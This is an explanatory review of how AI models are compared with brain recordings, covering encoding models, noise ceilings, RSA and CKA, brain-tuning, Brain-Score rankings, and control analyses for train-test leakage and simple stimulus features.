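# Brain recordings as a test of AI models and as a training signal: what neural similarity shows about understanding

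## How a model is compared with a brain, and the two uses of the comparison

Brain alignment is the measured similarity between the internal activity of an AI model and the activity of a brain processing the same images, sounds or text. It does not mean alignment with human values, the usual sense of the word in AI safety research. The practice comes from neuroscience. From 2014 onwards, researchers found that neural networks built for object recognition predicted activity in visual areas of the brain, and they have since tested large collections of models in a similar way, as Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues recount in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026).

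The comparison has two uses. Researchers can give a finished model a brain score, which measures how well its activity predicts or matches the recordings. They can also use the mismatch between model and brain as a training error and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. In both cases, people are tempted to conclude that a model with a high or rising score understands the material in a more human way.

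A model can also predict a brain recording for less interesting reasons. Long sentences affect both a language model and a reader differently from short ones, so sentence length alone will predict some of the recording. Sentence length, word length, a word's position in its sentence and the background of an image are all surface features, which a model can pick up on without grasping the content. A more capable model might also score higher just because it represents more features of every kind.

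### What the recordings contain

Most of the human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels. Active brain tissue draws fresh blood, so the signal follows neural activity, but it lags by several seconds and blurs fast events together. However, fMRI covers the whole brain, divided into small cubes called voxels. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on the standard method.

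Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages on the scalp within milliseconds but shows only roughly where they arise. Electrocorticography (ECoG) is fast and local because its electrodes sit on the surface of the brain, but they cover only part of it and only surgical patients have them. In animals, researchers can record single neurons. The same statistical approach works for all of these. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* lists applications to ECoG, magnetic recordings from outside the head and calcium imaging of cells.

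### One comparison, step by step

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, which gave about 33,000 time points per voxel. The researchers used three other stories only for testing. Participants heard one of these ten times and the other two five times each, and the researchers averaged the responses across repeats to reduce noise.

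The researchers then fed the text of the same stories to language models and stored the activity of one layer at every word. This gave a list of 768 numbers per word in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest. The scanner takes one picture every two seconds, which is slower than the words arrive, so the researchers resampled the lists to match its pace. They also made copies delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds to account for the lag in the blood response.

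Next comes a regression from model activity to brain activity. Write $X$ for the model's features, with one row per time point, and $Y$ for the recorded responses, with one column per voxel. Ridge regression looks for the weights $W$ that solve

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y_{\text{train}} - X_{\text{train}} W \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses this exact formula. It chooses $\alpha$ from six values between 0.1 and 10,000 by cross-validation, which selects the value that gives the best predictions on portions of the training data left out of the fit.

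The penalty matters because the features can outnumber the time points. Four delayed copies of a layer 9,216 units wide give 36,864 features for 33,000 time points. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce the training recordings perfectly, including their noise, and still fail to predict recordings for a new story. Antonello and colleagues suspect that, even with the penalty, this excess of features is why their scores stopped improving for models above 30 billion parameters.

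The researchers keep the weights fixed and predict the responses to the test stories. For each voxel, they correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones. The raw brain score is the average of these correlations over voxels and people. The fitted mapping is called the readout, and the features and readout together make up an encoding model. The language model is called frozen because it doesn't change during this procedure.

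### The noise ceiling, and why 0.50 is a quarter

A correlation of 0.30 may be a good score if little of the recording is predictable. When the same person hears the same story twice, the two recordings differ because the scanner is noisy and the person's attention, breathing and heartbeat vary. A model that receives only the story makes the same prediction both times, so it can't match both recordings exactly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach under these conditions.

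Suppose, with *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026), that a recording is the sum of a signal $S$, which the stimulus drives, and unrelated noise $N$. A perfect model predicts $S$, and its correlation with the recording is

$$r_{\text{ceiling}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}} .$$

The fraction under the square root is the explainable share of the variance. The root applies because only the recording contains noise, not the model's prediction. Two recordings of the same stimulus both contain noise, so the correlation between them equals the fraction itself, without the root.

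If a voxel has a ceiling of 0.60 and a model's predictions correlate with it at 0.30, the normalised correlation is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The model explains a quarter of the explainable variance, not half, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. The model accounts for 0.30² = 9% of the variance in the recording, and a perfect model would account for 0.60² = 36%. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that the square of the normalised correlation is the percentage of explainable variance explained. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) accordingly divides variance by the squared ceiling.

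Even good research groups can confuse correlation with explained variance. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) describe the encoding model that won a 2025 competition for predicting brain responses to films. They report a normalised correlation of 0.54 and conclude that it "captures 54% of explainable variance on average". The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so by their own definition of the ceiling the figure is about 29%, or slightly more if one squares the value for each brain region before averaging.

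The term "noise ceiling" is also ambiguous, because some authors use it for the correlation (0.60 in the example) and others for the variance share (0.36). Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, describe theirs as the amount of explainable variance and divide a correlation by it. If that number is strictly a variance share, the voxel above would score 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83. Models within one study can still be compared, since every model gets the same divisor, but percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

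Averaging $n$ recordings of the same stimulus raises the ceiling, because it divides the noise variance by $n$ and leaves the signal unchanged. With ten repeats, the example voxel's ceiling rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and the same model's raw correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.46. In very noisy voxels, the ceiling estimate is unreliable and normalised scores can exceed 1, so Antonello and colleagues set a minimum ceiling of 0.25.

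When a study presents the stimulus to each person only once, researchers often estimate the ceiling by correlating one person's responses with the average of everyone else's. This method treats everything individual about a brain as noise, and whether another brain is the right reference is a separate question.

### Comparisons without a fitted readout

Ridge regression helps the model considerably because it can amplify the few features that matter and suppress the rest. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether the model and the brain treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar or different, without reweighting any features.

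For each system one builds a table of dissimilarities, with a row and a column for every stimulus. In the version that Höfling and colleagues use, the entry for stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the pattern of activity that stimulus $i$ evokes across all voxels or all model units. The diagonal is zero, because a stimulus does not differ from itself. The RSA score is the correlation between the model's table and the brain's:

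$$\text{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D^{\text{model}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j .$$

Höfling and colleagues test on 102 short video clips, which make 5,151 pairs. If a brain area responds similarly to two clips of people cooking and quite differently to a clip of surf, a model scores well when its activity groups the clips the same way. *Representational geometry* points out the practical advantage that nobody has to match voxels to model units, because the brain's table and the model's table have the same rows and columns.

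Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on a similar idea. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks with one another. With $X$ and $Y$ holding the activity of the two systems, one row per stimulus and the mean of every column set to zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F} .$$

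*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA can be read as the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, running from 0 to 1. Rotating one system's activity or scaling all of it by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, according to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). Ridge regression is largely insensitive to such stretching, apart from the effect of the penalty. The same model can therefore look close to the brain on one measure and distant on another, and the choice of measure favours some kinds of model.

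### Scoring, selecting and training

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, give a compact statement of what separates the two uses. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and $g_\phi$ the readout with weights $\phi$. Every encoding model solves

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta,\; \phi} \; \mathcal{L}\big(Y,\; g_\phi(f_\theta(X))\big),$$

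where $X$ is now the stimulus itself and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The difference lies in $\Theta$, the set of model weights that the fit may choose from:

$$\{\theta_0\} \;\subset\; \{\theta_0 + \Delta(\psi)\} \;\subset\; \mathbb{R}^d .$$

Scoring keeps the model's weights fixed at their original values $\theta_0$ and uses the recordings only to fit the readout. Full fine-tuning can change all $d$ of the model's weights. An adapter is an intermediate option that adds a small set of extra parameters $\psi$, which can shift the original weights only in a limited number of ways. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices.

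Researchers can freeze a model's weights and still train a large readout on top, in which case the score depends on the readout as well as the model. The competition-winning model of d'Ascoli and colleagues keeps its language, audio and video models frozen but adds an eight-layer transformer on top of them. Without that transformer, its average correlation drops from 0.31 to 0.23. Ying and colleagues change the model's weights but train only about 61 million parameters in all, while the frozen model they compare their method with has a readout of 1.1 billion parameters.

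Brain-tuning updates a pretrained model's weights so that it predicts brain recordings better. In Moussa and colleagues' version, a speech model processes a stretch of a recorded story, a pooling layer averages its output, and a linear layer predicts the fMRI response from that average. The squared error is then backpropagated to update both the linear layer and the model's transformer layers. Only the early stage that turns sound into features stays fixed. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) later did the same using LoRA with 0.625% of the model's parameters, or about 560,000 for a model with 90 million.

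A model trained on nothing but brain data may lose the skill it came with, so researchers often keep the original task in the loss. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, train language models on the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega_{\text{lm}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \omega_{\text{ba}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}},$$

where the first part is the ordinary language-modelling loss and the second falls as the predicted brain activity comes closer to the recorded activity. They set the weights to 0.1 and 10, to balance losses of different sizes. By reversing the sign of the brain gradient before it reaches the model, they can use nearly the same set-up to make alignment worse on purpose.

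Selecting the layer or model with the best score falls between scoring and training. Antonello and colleagues report, for each model size, the layer that predicted best. Höfling and colleagues choose among up to 15 layers in each of 47 models, though they choose on the training clips and report the result on separate test clips. Neither group changes any weights, but the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by chance. If fifty models are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random error, the top score will on average be a little over two standard errors above that model's true value. A fresh test set removes this bias, but not the slower selection that happens when developers read the rankings and build their next model to resemble the top one.

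Choosing a model by how well it matches brain recordings still applies far less pressure than training on them. Choosing one model out of a thousand uses at most about ten bits of information from the recordings, while gradient descent can use the recordings to adjust hundreds of thousands of parameters, or many millions.

### Why training uses up the test

Once a model has been trained on brain recordings, a high score on those recordings shows that the training worked. It is no longer evidence, as it would be for a frozen model, that the model came to resemble the brain by some other route. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) describes the same mistake in a neighbouring field, where networks pretrained on brain scans predict measures of people's cognition. Two such networks reached correlations of 0.30 and 0.32 after fine-tuning that directly maximised the same correlation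 measure on the training data. The paper calls this a "metric-training tautology".

Testing a model on recordings kept out of training makes the result more reliable, but how much more depends on which recordings were kept out. Moussa and colleagues trained on 24 of their 27 stories, used 2 to decide when to stop training and kept 1 for the test. The two validation stories can't also serve as a test, because they influenced which version of the model was kept. A good result on the remaining story rules out memorised stories as the explanation, but the recording comes from the same listener in the same scanner, and the model could have learned patterns specific to either.

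Other tests reach further:

- **New people.** Ying and colleagues train on three people, freeze the adapter and fit only a new readout for a fourth.
- **New laboratories.** Moussa and Toneva tune on autobiographical stories and test on 16 other people who heard a fictional one, in a separately collected dataset.
- **New recording methods.** A model tuned on fMRI could face EEG or ECoG, whose errors have nothing to do with blood flow.
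- **Behaviour.** Merlin and Toneva run their models on more than 200 language datasets that involve no brain data at all.

Behaviour is the measure furthest from the training signal, but some of a gain there might come from the additional exposure to stories, or from the mild disturbance of training towards a noisy target. Researchers check for this with a mismatched-recording control, in which they repeat the same training with recordings that they have shuffled, permuted or shifted in time so that they no longer match the stimuli. Moussa and colleagues permute their fMRI data in blocks, and Merlin and Toneva permute the order of the images. Any improvement that remains with the mismatched recordings cannot come from the brain's response to the stimuli.

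### Three things "understanding" might mean

Even if a model does well on a fair test, the claim that it understands as people do could mean that the model and the brain contain the same information, that they perform the same computation on it, or that they show the same competence. There can be strong evidence for one of these and none for the others.

A brain score is most directly evidence about the information that a model and a brain area share. According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, if features predict activity in a brain area, we can conclude that "some information" in those features is also present there. They do not say how much information or which, so it could be the meaning of the sentence or its length.

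Showing what a system computes takes more evidence than showing what information it contains, because it may not use all of that information. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. To find out what information a system uses, researchers have to remove or alter it and observe the effects downstream. Even then, they learn only that a component matters, not which operation it performs.

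Systems with similar activity can also perform different computations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that had perfectly learned an easy and a hard classification. The easy one accounted for over half of the variance in the network's internal activity, and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, such a network looks very similar to one that has learned only the easy classification. Höfling and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary alignment scores may be enough to pick a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that claims about shared computation may need a stronger basis.

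We can infer little about a system's internal workings from what it can do. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for simple networks with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Replacing the layers with $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output identical for every input because the two changes cancel. But the activity between the layers can be very different, and so can the table of similarities that RSA would compare. They could even pick a solution whose internal activity, when plotted, draws an elephant. However, they also find that networks that must keep working when their own weights are noisy have to organise their activity around the task. If brains face the same demand, which seems plausible for living tissue, then a match with a brain is more informative than this freedom suggests,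 at least about the task being solved.

Published claims often conflate these meanings. Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain signals improve a model's "semantic understanding". Their evidence is that the tuned model predicts activity in language areas better and depends less on low-level sound features, which concerns information, and that it does better on speech tasks, which concerns competence. These tests do not address whether the tuned model and the listener arrive at the meaning of a story by similar steps.

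## Ranking models by how well they predict brain activity

Brain scores became influential because models that do their task better also tend to predict brain activity better. This pattern first drew wide attention in vision, and seven years later researchers reported a similar one for language.

### Object recognition in monkeys

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals pass along a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It begins with V1, which responds mainly to edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A simple classifier can tell from IT activity what kind of object is in view, even when the object has moved, turned or changed size. In the early 2010s, researchers had good models of V1 but had little success predicting activity in V4 and IT.

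In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at thousands of images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs or boats, against an unrelated background. The researchers ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole picture. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier identified the object's category from the network's output, and how well a linear regression on the same output predicted the IT recordings.

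About 2,000 of the networks had randomly drawn designs. Another 2,000 came from a search for accurate object recognition, and about 1,900 from a search for good predictions of IT. Accuracy and IT prediction were positively correlated in all three groups, at 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 in the search for accuracy. The most accurate networks from that search predicted IT as well as the networks selected for predicting IT. But the networks selected for predicting IT did not recognize objects as well as those selected for accuracy.

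Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network and tuned it to recognise a different set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, about twice as much as the best earlier model. This figure is a share of variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70. The layer below the top predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative. The researchers used brain data only to fit the final regression, not to build the network.

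To check whether knowing an object's category is enough to predict IT, the researchers tried a hypothetical model that had the correct category labels and nothing else. It predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The V4 result is more striking because the search rewarded only recognition at the top of the network, yet a middle layer came to resemble V4, a middle stage of the visual system.

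### The Brain-Score platform

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) explains that a laboratory usually tests its model on its own data, so nobody can tell whether a new model is better than the last one. Brain-Score instead runs every model through the same benchmarks. Each benchmark combines a dataset, a procedure for repeating the experiment on a model, and a metric for comparing the results.

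To enter, a model has to take pixels as input and consist of artificial neurons. Its developers have to state which layer stands for which brain area, and the model must be able to attempt the tasks that the human or animal participants did. In 2020 the neural benchmarks used electrode recordings from monkeys, and the behavioural ones used people's choices in object-matching tasks. The overall score was the plain average of a model's scores $s_k$ on all $K$ benchmarks:

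$$\text{Brain-Score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k .$$

Schrimpf and colleagues weighted the benchmarks equally because any other choice seemed arbitrary. However, equal weights do not give benchmarks equal influence on the ranking. Suppose model A scores 0.52 on a neural benchmark and 0.30 on a behavioural one, while model B scores 0.50 and 0.60. B ranks higher, with an average of 0.55 to A's 0.41, and the neural benchmark hardly affects the result because the two models barely differ on it.

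*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found something similar on the real leaderboard when it analysed 80 models with complete results on 69 metrics. Behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while neural scores explained only 33.33%, so a model's rank depended mostly on behaviour. The two shares add up to more than 100% because models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do somewhat better on the other. The average correlation between metrics was only 0.198, so a model's score on one metric was a poor predictor of its score on another.

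A public ranking also encourages developers to tune their models to it. Schrimpf and colleagues proposed limiting how often developers can see test scores, and they allow laboratories to keep their data private. They also wanted to keep adding benchmarks. They argue that if a model fits enough benchmarks and then does well on the newest, it may have "overfit" the whole domain, which the field can count as success. This follows only if the benchmarks can distinguish a right model from a wrong one, and adding more of the same type doesn't guarantee that.

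### Forty-three language models

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the approach to language. They tested 43 models, from simple lists of word vectors to the transformers of the time, on three sets of recordings. For each model, they reported the score of its best layer on the 20% of the material left out of the fit. GPT2-xl scored highest overall. It is the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and is very small by current standards.

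| Recording | People | Material | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-xl, relative to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, per voxel | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages, read | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| ECoG, per electrode | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI, per brain region | 5 | stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

The abstract reports that the best models predict "nearly 100% of explainable variance" in responses to sentences, which became the study's best-known result. But very little of the variance was explainable. A perfect score on the ECoG data means a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variance in the recordings. The ceiling is also estimated by comparing participants with one another and extrapolating from only five participants to infinitely many. On the stories, which are closest to everyday language,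 the score was 32% of the ceiling correlation, which when squared is roughly 10% of the explainable variance.

To find what distinguished high-scoring models from low-scoring ones, Schrimpf and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. Better predictors tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the three datasets, though the correlation was not significant for the ECoG data alone. Performance on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction.

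Models with higher brain scores also predicted human reading times better (a correlation of 0.65), as did models that were better at predicting the next word (0.67). The reading times came from about 180 people who read stories one word at a time at their own pace. People slow down at words that are hard to process.

A correlation of 0.44 means that skill at next-word prediction accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in brain score. Many of the 43 models are also variants of a few families, such as BERT and GPT, so they provide fewer than 43 independent data points. However, the researchers found the same relationship within each class of model, which makes it less likely that the relationship merely reflects transformers being better than older designs at everything.

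Untrained models can also partly predict brain activity, which is the result hardest to reconcile with treating a brain score as a measure of understanding. The researchers set the weights of all 43 models to random values and fitted only the readout. Untrained GPT2-xl reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Training raised scores by an average of 53%. Most of that gain was on the passages, and on the other two datasets training sometimes made no difference or lowered the score. Models that scored well untrained also tended to score well after training (a correlation of 0.74).

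The number of features alone does not explain the untrained models' scores. When Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random vector as long as GPT2-xl's, the average score was below 15%. They suggest that the transformer's architecture helps even with random weights, because it blends each word with those before it, over several spans of text. They compare this to the structure that evolution may have given the human cortex before any learning. That may be right, but an untrained network has learned nothing about what words mean, so only the gain from training could be evidence of understanding. Later reanalyses of the same three datasets tested how much of that gain simple features can explain.

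### Evidence that brains predict words

The 43 models differed in size, design and training text, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) dealt with this by training 36 transformers of different shapes on the same Dutch Wikipedia text. They saved each one at about 100 points during training and compared the resulting 3,600 networks with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond.

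The more accurately a network predicted words, the better it predicted brain activity (its "brain score"). For the middle layers, the correlation between the two was 0.81 with fMRI and 0.86 with MEG. The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much accuracy, amount of training, number of layers and other properties each contributed to the brain score, and accuracy contributed most.

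Their untrained networks averaged a raw correlation of 0.019 with fMRI, about a third of the best score of 0.056. The most accurate networks, which predicted 46% of words correctly, matched the brain significantly less well than somewhat weaker ones, an early hint of the later divergence between capability and brain score. In MEG, a typical trained network scored 0.041 against a noise ceiling of 0.020, so this ceiling, which was also estimated from other people's brain recordings, was clearly not an upper limit.

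*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for prediction in the brain more directly. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast. Fifty other people guessed each of the transcript's 5,113 words from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they predicted well were largely the ones that GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79).

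The patients had no instructions to guess the next word, but their brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they heard it. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the recordings fitted its prediction before the word began and the word the speaker actually said afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher for words to which GPT-2 had assigned a lower probability.

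The predictions also depended on context. GPT-2 represents the word "shot" differently when the topic is photography than when it is basketball. When the researchers swapped GPT-2's representations between different occurrences of the same word, predictions of brain activity became substantially worse, so the patients' brains were responding to more than the identity of each word.

This is stronger evidence than a ranking, because the researchers asked what information should be in the brain at a particular moment and then found it there. But neighbouring words are related, so activity left over from "once upon a" could look like a prediction of "time". Goldstein and colleagues removed repeated word pairs and checked that the upcoming word added information beyond the word just before it, although others still dispute whether such controls are enough. Even if the brain predicts words, it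 may do so very differently from GPT-2. The researchers write that "the internal word-processing mechanisms are not the same" and claim only that the two share broader principles, such as predicting words and representing them in context.

### From correlation to shared computation

The argument that connects these rankings to claims about the brain has four steps:

1. Among many models, those that do a task better also predict brain activity better.
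2. Nobody fitted the models to brain data, apart from the readout, so training on the task must have produced the features that match.
3. Evolution and learning have shaped the brain to do the same task, or one much like it.
4. The model and the brain have therefore arrived at similar computations.

The studies above support the first step well for the models of their time. The second is partly true, but untrained networks also predict brain activity to some extent, so some of the match exists before training. The third is a plausible assumption that the rankings don't test. People use language for much more than predicting the next word, and they learn it from far less text than a language model does.

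The fourth step is the weakest, because a more capable model might score higher simply by supplying the regression with more kinds of features. Brain scores would then rise with capability even if the model and the brain used their features in quite different ways.

The GLUE result counts somewhat against this explanation, because if general richness were all that mattered, performance on other language tasks might also correlate with brain scores. But Schrimpf and colleagues tested existing models on those tasks and did not train new models to do them. They considered retraining many models on many tasks too expensive. They also point out that the field developed its architectures with next-word prediction in mind, so the influence of that task might be impossible to remove.

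A ranking can show that a model's features contain useful information, but not why that information helps to predict the recordings. Caucheteux and King found that a language model's features predicted activity even in early visual cortex, which is not expected to represent the meaning of a sentence. They attribute this to the features also encoding a word's position and where sentences begin and end, which coincided with what appeared on the screen. This side effect is easy to recognise in visual cortex, but in a language area it would be mistaken for a success of the model.

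### When different models score alike

Comparing models that differ in a single respect can show why some features predict brain activity better than others. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons among 224 vision models, using fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted high-level visual cortex almost equally well, as did models with quite different training objectives. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

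This makes it hard to infer shared computation from brain scores. A transformer compares distant parts of an image directly, while a convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods. If both score the same, we can't tell from the score which works more like the brain. But the effect of the training images fits the more modest view that brain scores measure shared information, since models trained on similar images can encode similar information. Conwell and colleagues also found that models with similar scores could differ clearly in their internal representations, and suggested that the usual methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible.

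*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports the same result, and Höfling and colleagues report in 2026 that many distinct vision models are equivalent in their brain alignment. Among the 43 language models, transformers clearly beat older designs, which seems to conflict with these findings. But those models differed in size, training text and objective as well as architecture, so the ranking can't show which of these made the difference.

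### Brain-Score in 2026

Brain-Score is still in use and has grown well beyond its original monkey recordings. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, it began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project, and MIT and the Swiss university EPFL have since developed it together. Version 2.0 added language models, and researchers can now test models on dozens of neural and behavioural datasets. The home page, Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks*, describes a leaderboard that gives each model's score on every benchmark and ranks models by their average over all of them, the same basic rule as in 2020.

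*BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a framework similar to Brain-Score, comes from a Stanford laboratory and covers more than 60 architectures for images, video and language. Schrimpf's own group has moved from ranking models towards asking what raises the scores. *Scaling brain models* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compares over 600 vision models on eight datasets and treats the model's original training, further training on neural data and the readout as three separate things that researchers can scale up. Separating them lets researchers at least ask how much of a high score comes from the model and how much from the readout.

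Some Brain-Score users are now testing whether high scores mean what they seem to mean. MIT Quest lists an August 2026 conference paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues on Gestalt processing, the human tendency to see separate parts as a whole. According to its title, networks that perform well on Brain-Score's Gestalt benchmark "do not support human-like Gestalt processing".

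## Control analyses with simple stimulus features

Each layer of GPT2-xl, the highest scorer among the 43 language models, has 1,600 features, and some combination of them will track sentence length or a sentence's position in a passage. Researchers can check how much these simple properties matter by fitting a regression on them alone and testing it on the same recordings. If the regression predicts the recordings nearly as well as the language model does, the model's score is weak evidence that the model and the brain share anything beyond these properties.

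### Variance partitioning

Suppose the simple features explain 0.10 of the variance in a recording and the language model's features explain 0.11. We can't tell from these scores whether the two sets of features explain the same part of the recording or different parts. To find out, variance partitioning adds a third regression that uses both sets together. Suppose it explains 0.12.

The language model then adds 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 to the simple features, and the simple features add 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01 to the language model. Either set can explain the remaining 0.09 without the other. Someone who saw only the language model's score would credit the model with all 0.11, although only 0.02 of that requires a language model.

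Researchers often report the overlap as a percentage of what the language model explains:

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LM}}}\right) \times 100\% = \left(1 - \frac{0.02}{0.11}\right) \times 100\% \approx 82\% .$$

Each $R^2$ compares the squared error on test data with the error from always predicting the training average, so useless features can score below zero.

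The shared 0.09 can't be clearly attributed to either set of features. If the longer sentences in an experiment also say more complicated things, length and complexity vary together, and no regression on those recordings can separate their effects. Researchers usually credit the overlap to the simpler features because that explanation assumes less. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't establish which features are responsible. To test that, researchers need stimuli in which the two properties vary independently, or they have to remove a property such as word length from the model's activity and measure how far the score falls.

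The estimate of 0.02 can also be too low or too high. Adding 1,600 features to a regression with little data can make its predictions worse, which hides a real contribution from the language model. A single ridge penalty strong enough for 1,600 features would also shrink the weight of a single feature, such as sentence length, almost to zero, so careful studies use banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty. The estimate is too high if the simple features measure a surface property imprecisely, because the language model's estimated contribution then includes whatever they miss.

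### How shuffled test data leak

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets (passages, single sentences and stories) that had been used to rank 43 models. Before partitioning the variance, they had to address how earlier studies had chosen their test data.

Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test material at random, so in the passage dataset, the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training data while the second was in the test data. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. A regression can therefore predict the response to the second sentence fairly well by blending the responses to its neighbours, a problem known as train-test leakage.

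To see how much leakage alone could achieve, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contain no language and encode only which recordings were made close together. They started with a table in which each sentence has its own row and column, with a 1 where the two meet and 0 everywhere else. They then blurred the table slightly within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences have similar rows and sentences from different passages have nothing in common.

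With shuffled test data, these features beat GPT2-xl in both experiments in the passage dataset, and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-xl explained. On the ECoG data they did 92% as well as GPT2-xl. On the stories their $R^2$ was more than 100 times as large as GPT2-xl's.

Contiguous splits avoid this problem by holding out whole passages, sentences or stories. With these splits, the language-free features scored exactly zero, because the columns for a test passage are all zeros in the training data. GPT2-xl also scored lower, but it still predicted some of the activity in the passage and ECoG datasets. On the stories, after correction for multiple tests, it did no better than a constant guess in any of the 60 brain regions, although the group's later analysis found a small positive correlation across the five participants.

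Leakage does not raise all scores equally, so it can also reverse comparisons, for example between a model's layers. In the passage dataset, GPT2-xl's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two layer profiles was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

Some of what the language-free features predict is probably linguistic, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. But if features that contain no words can get the top score on the benchmark, a top score is very little evidence about how a model processes words.

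### Untrained models and sentence length

Feghhi and colleagues found that simple features can account for the high score of untrained GPT2-xl, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a sign that the transformer architecture itself might be brain-like. For the passage data, they used the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, from first to fourth. With contiguous splits, these two features predicted the data better than any combination that included the untrained network. They accounted for 98.4% of the variance the network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. Adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction. On the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence was enough to account for the network's score.

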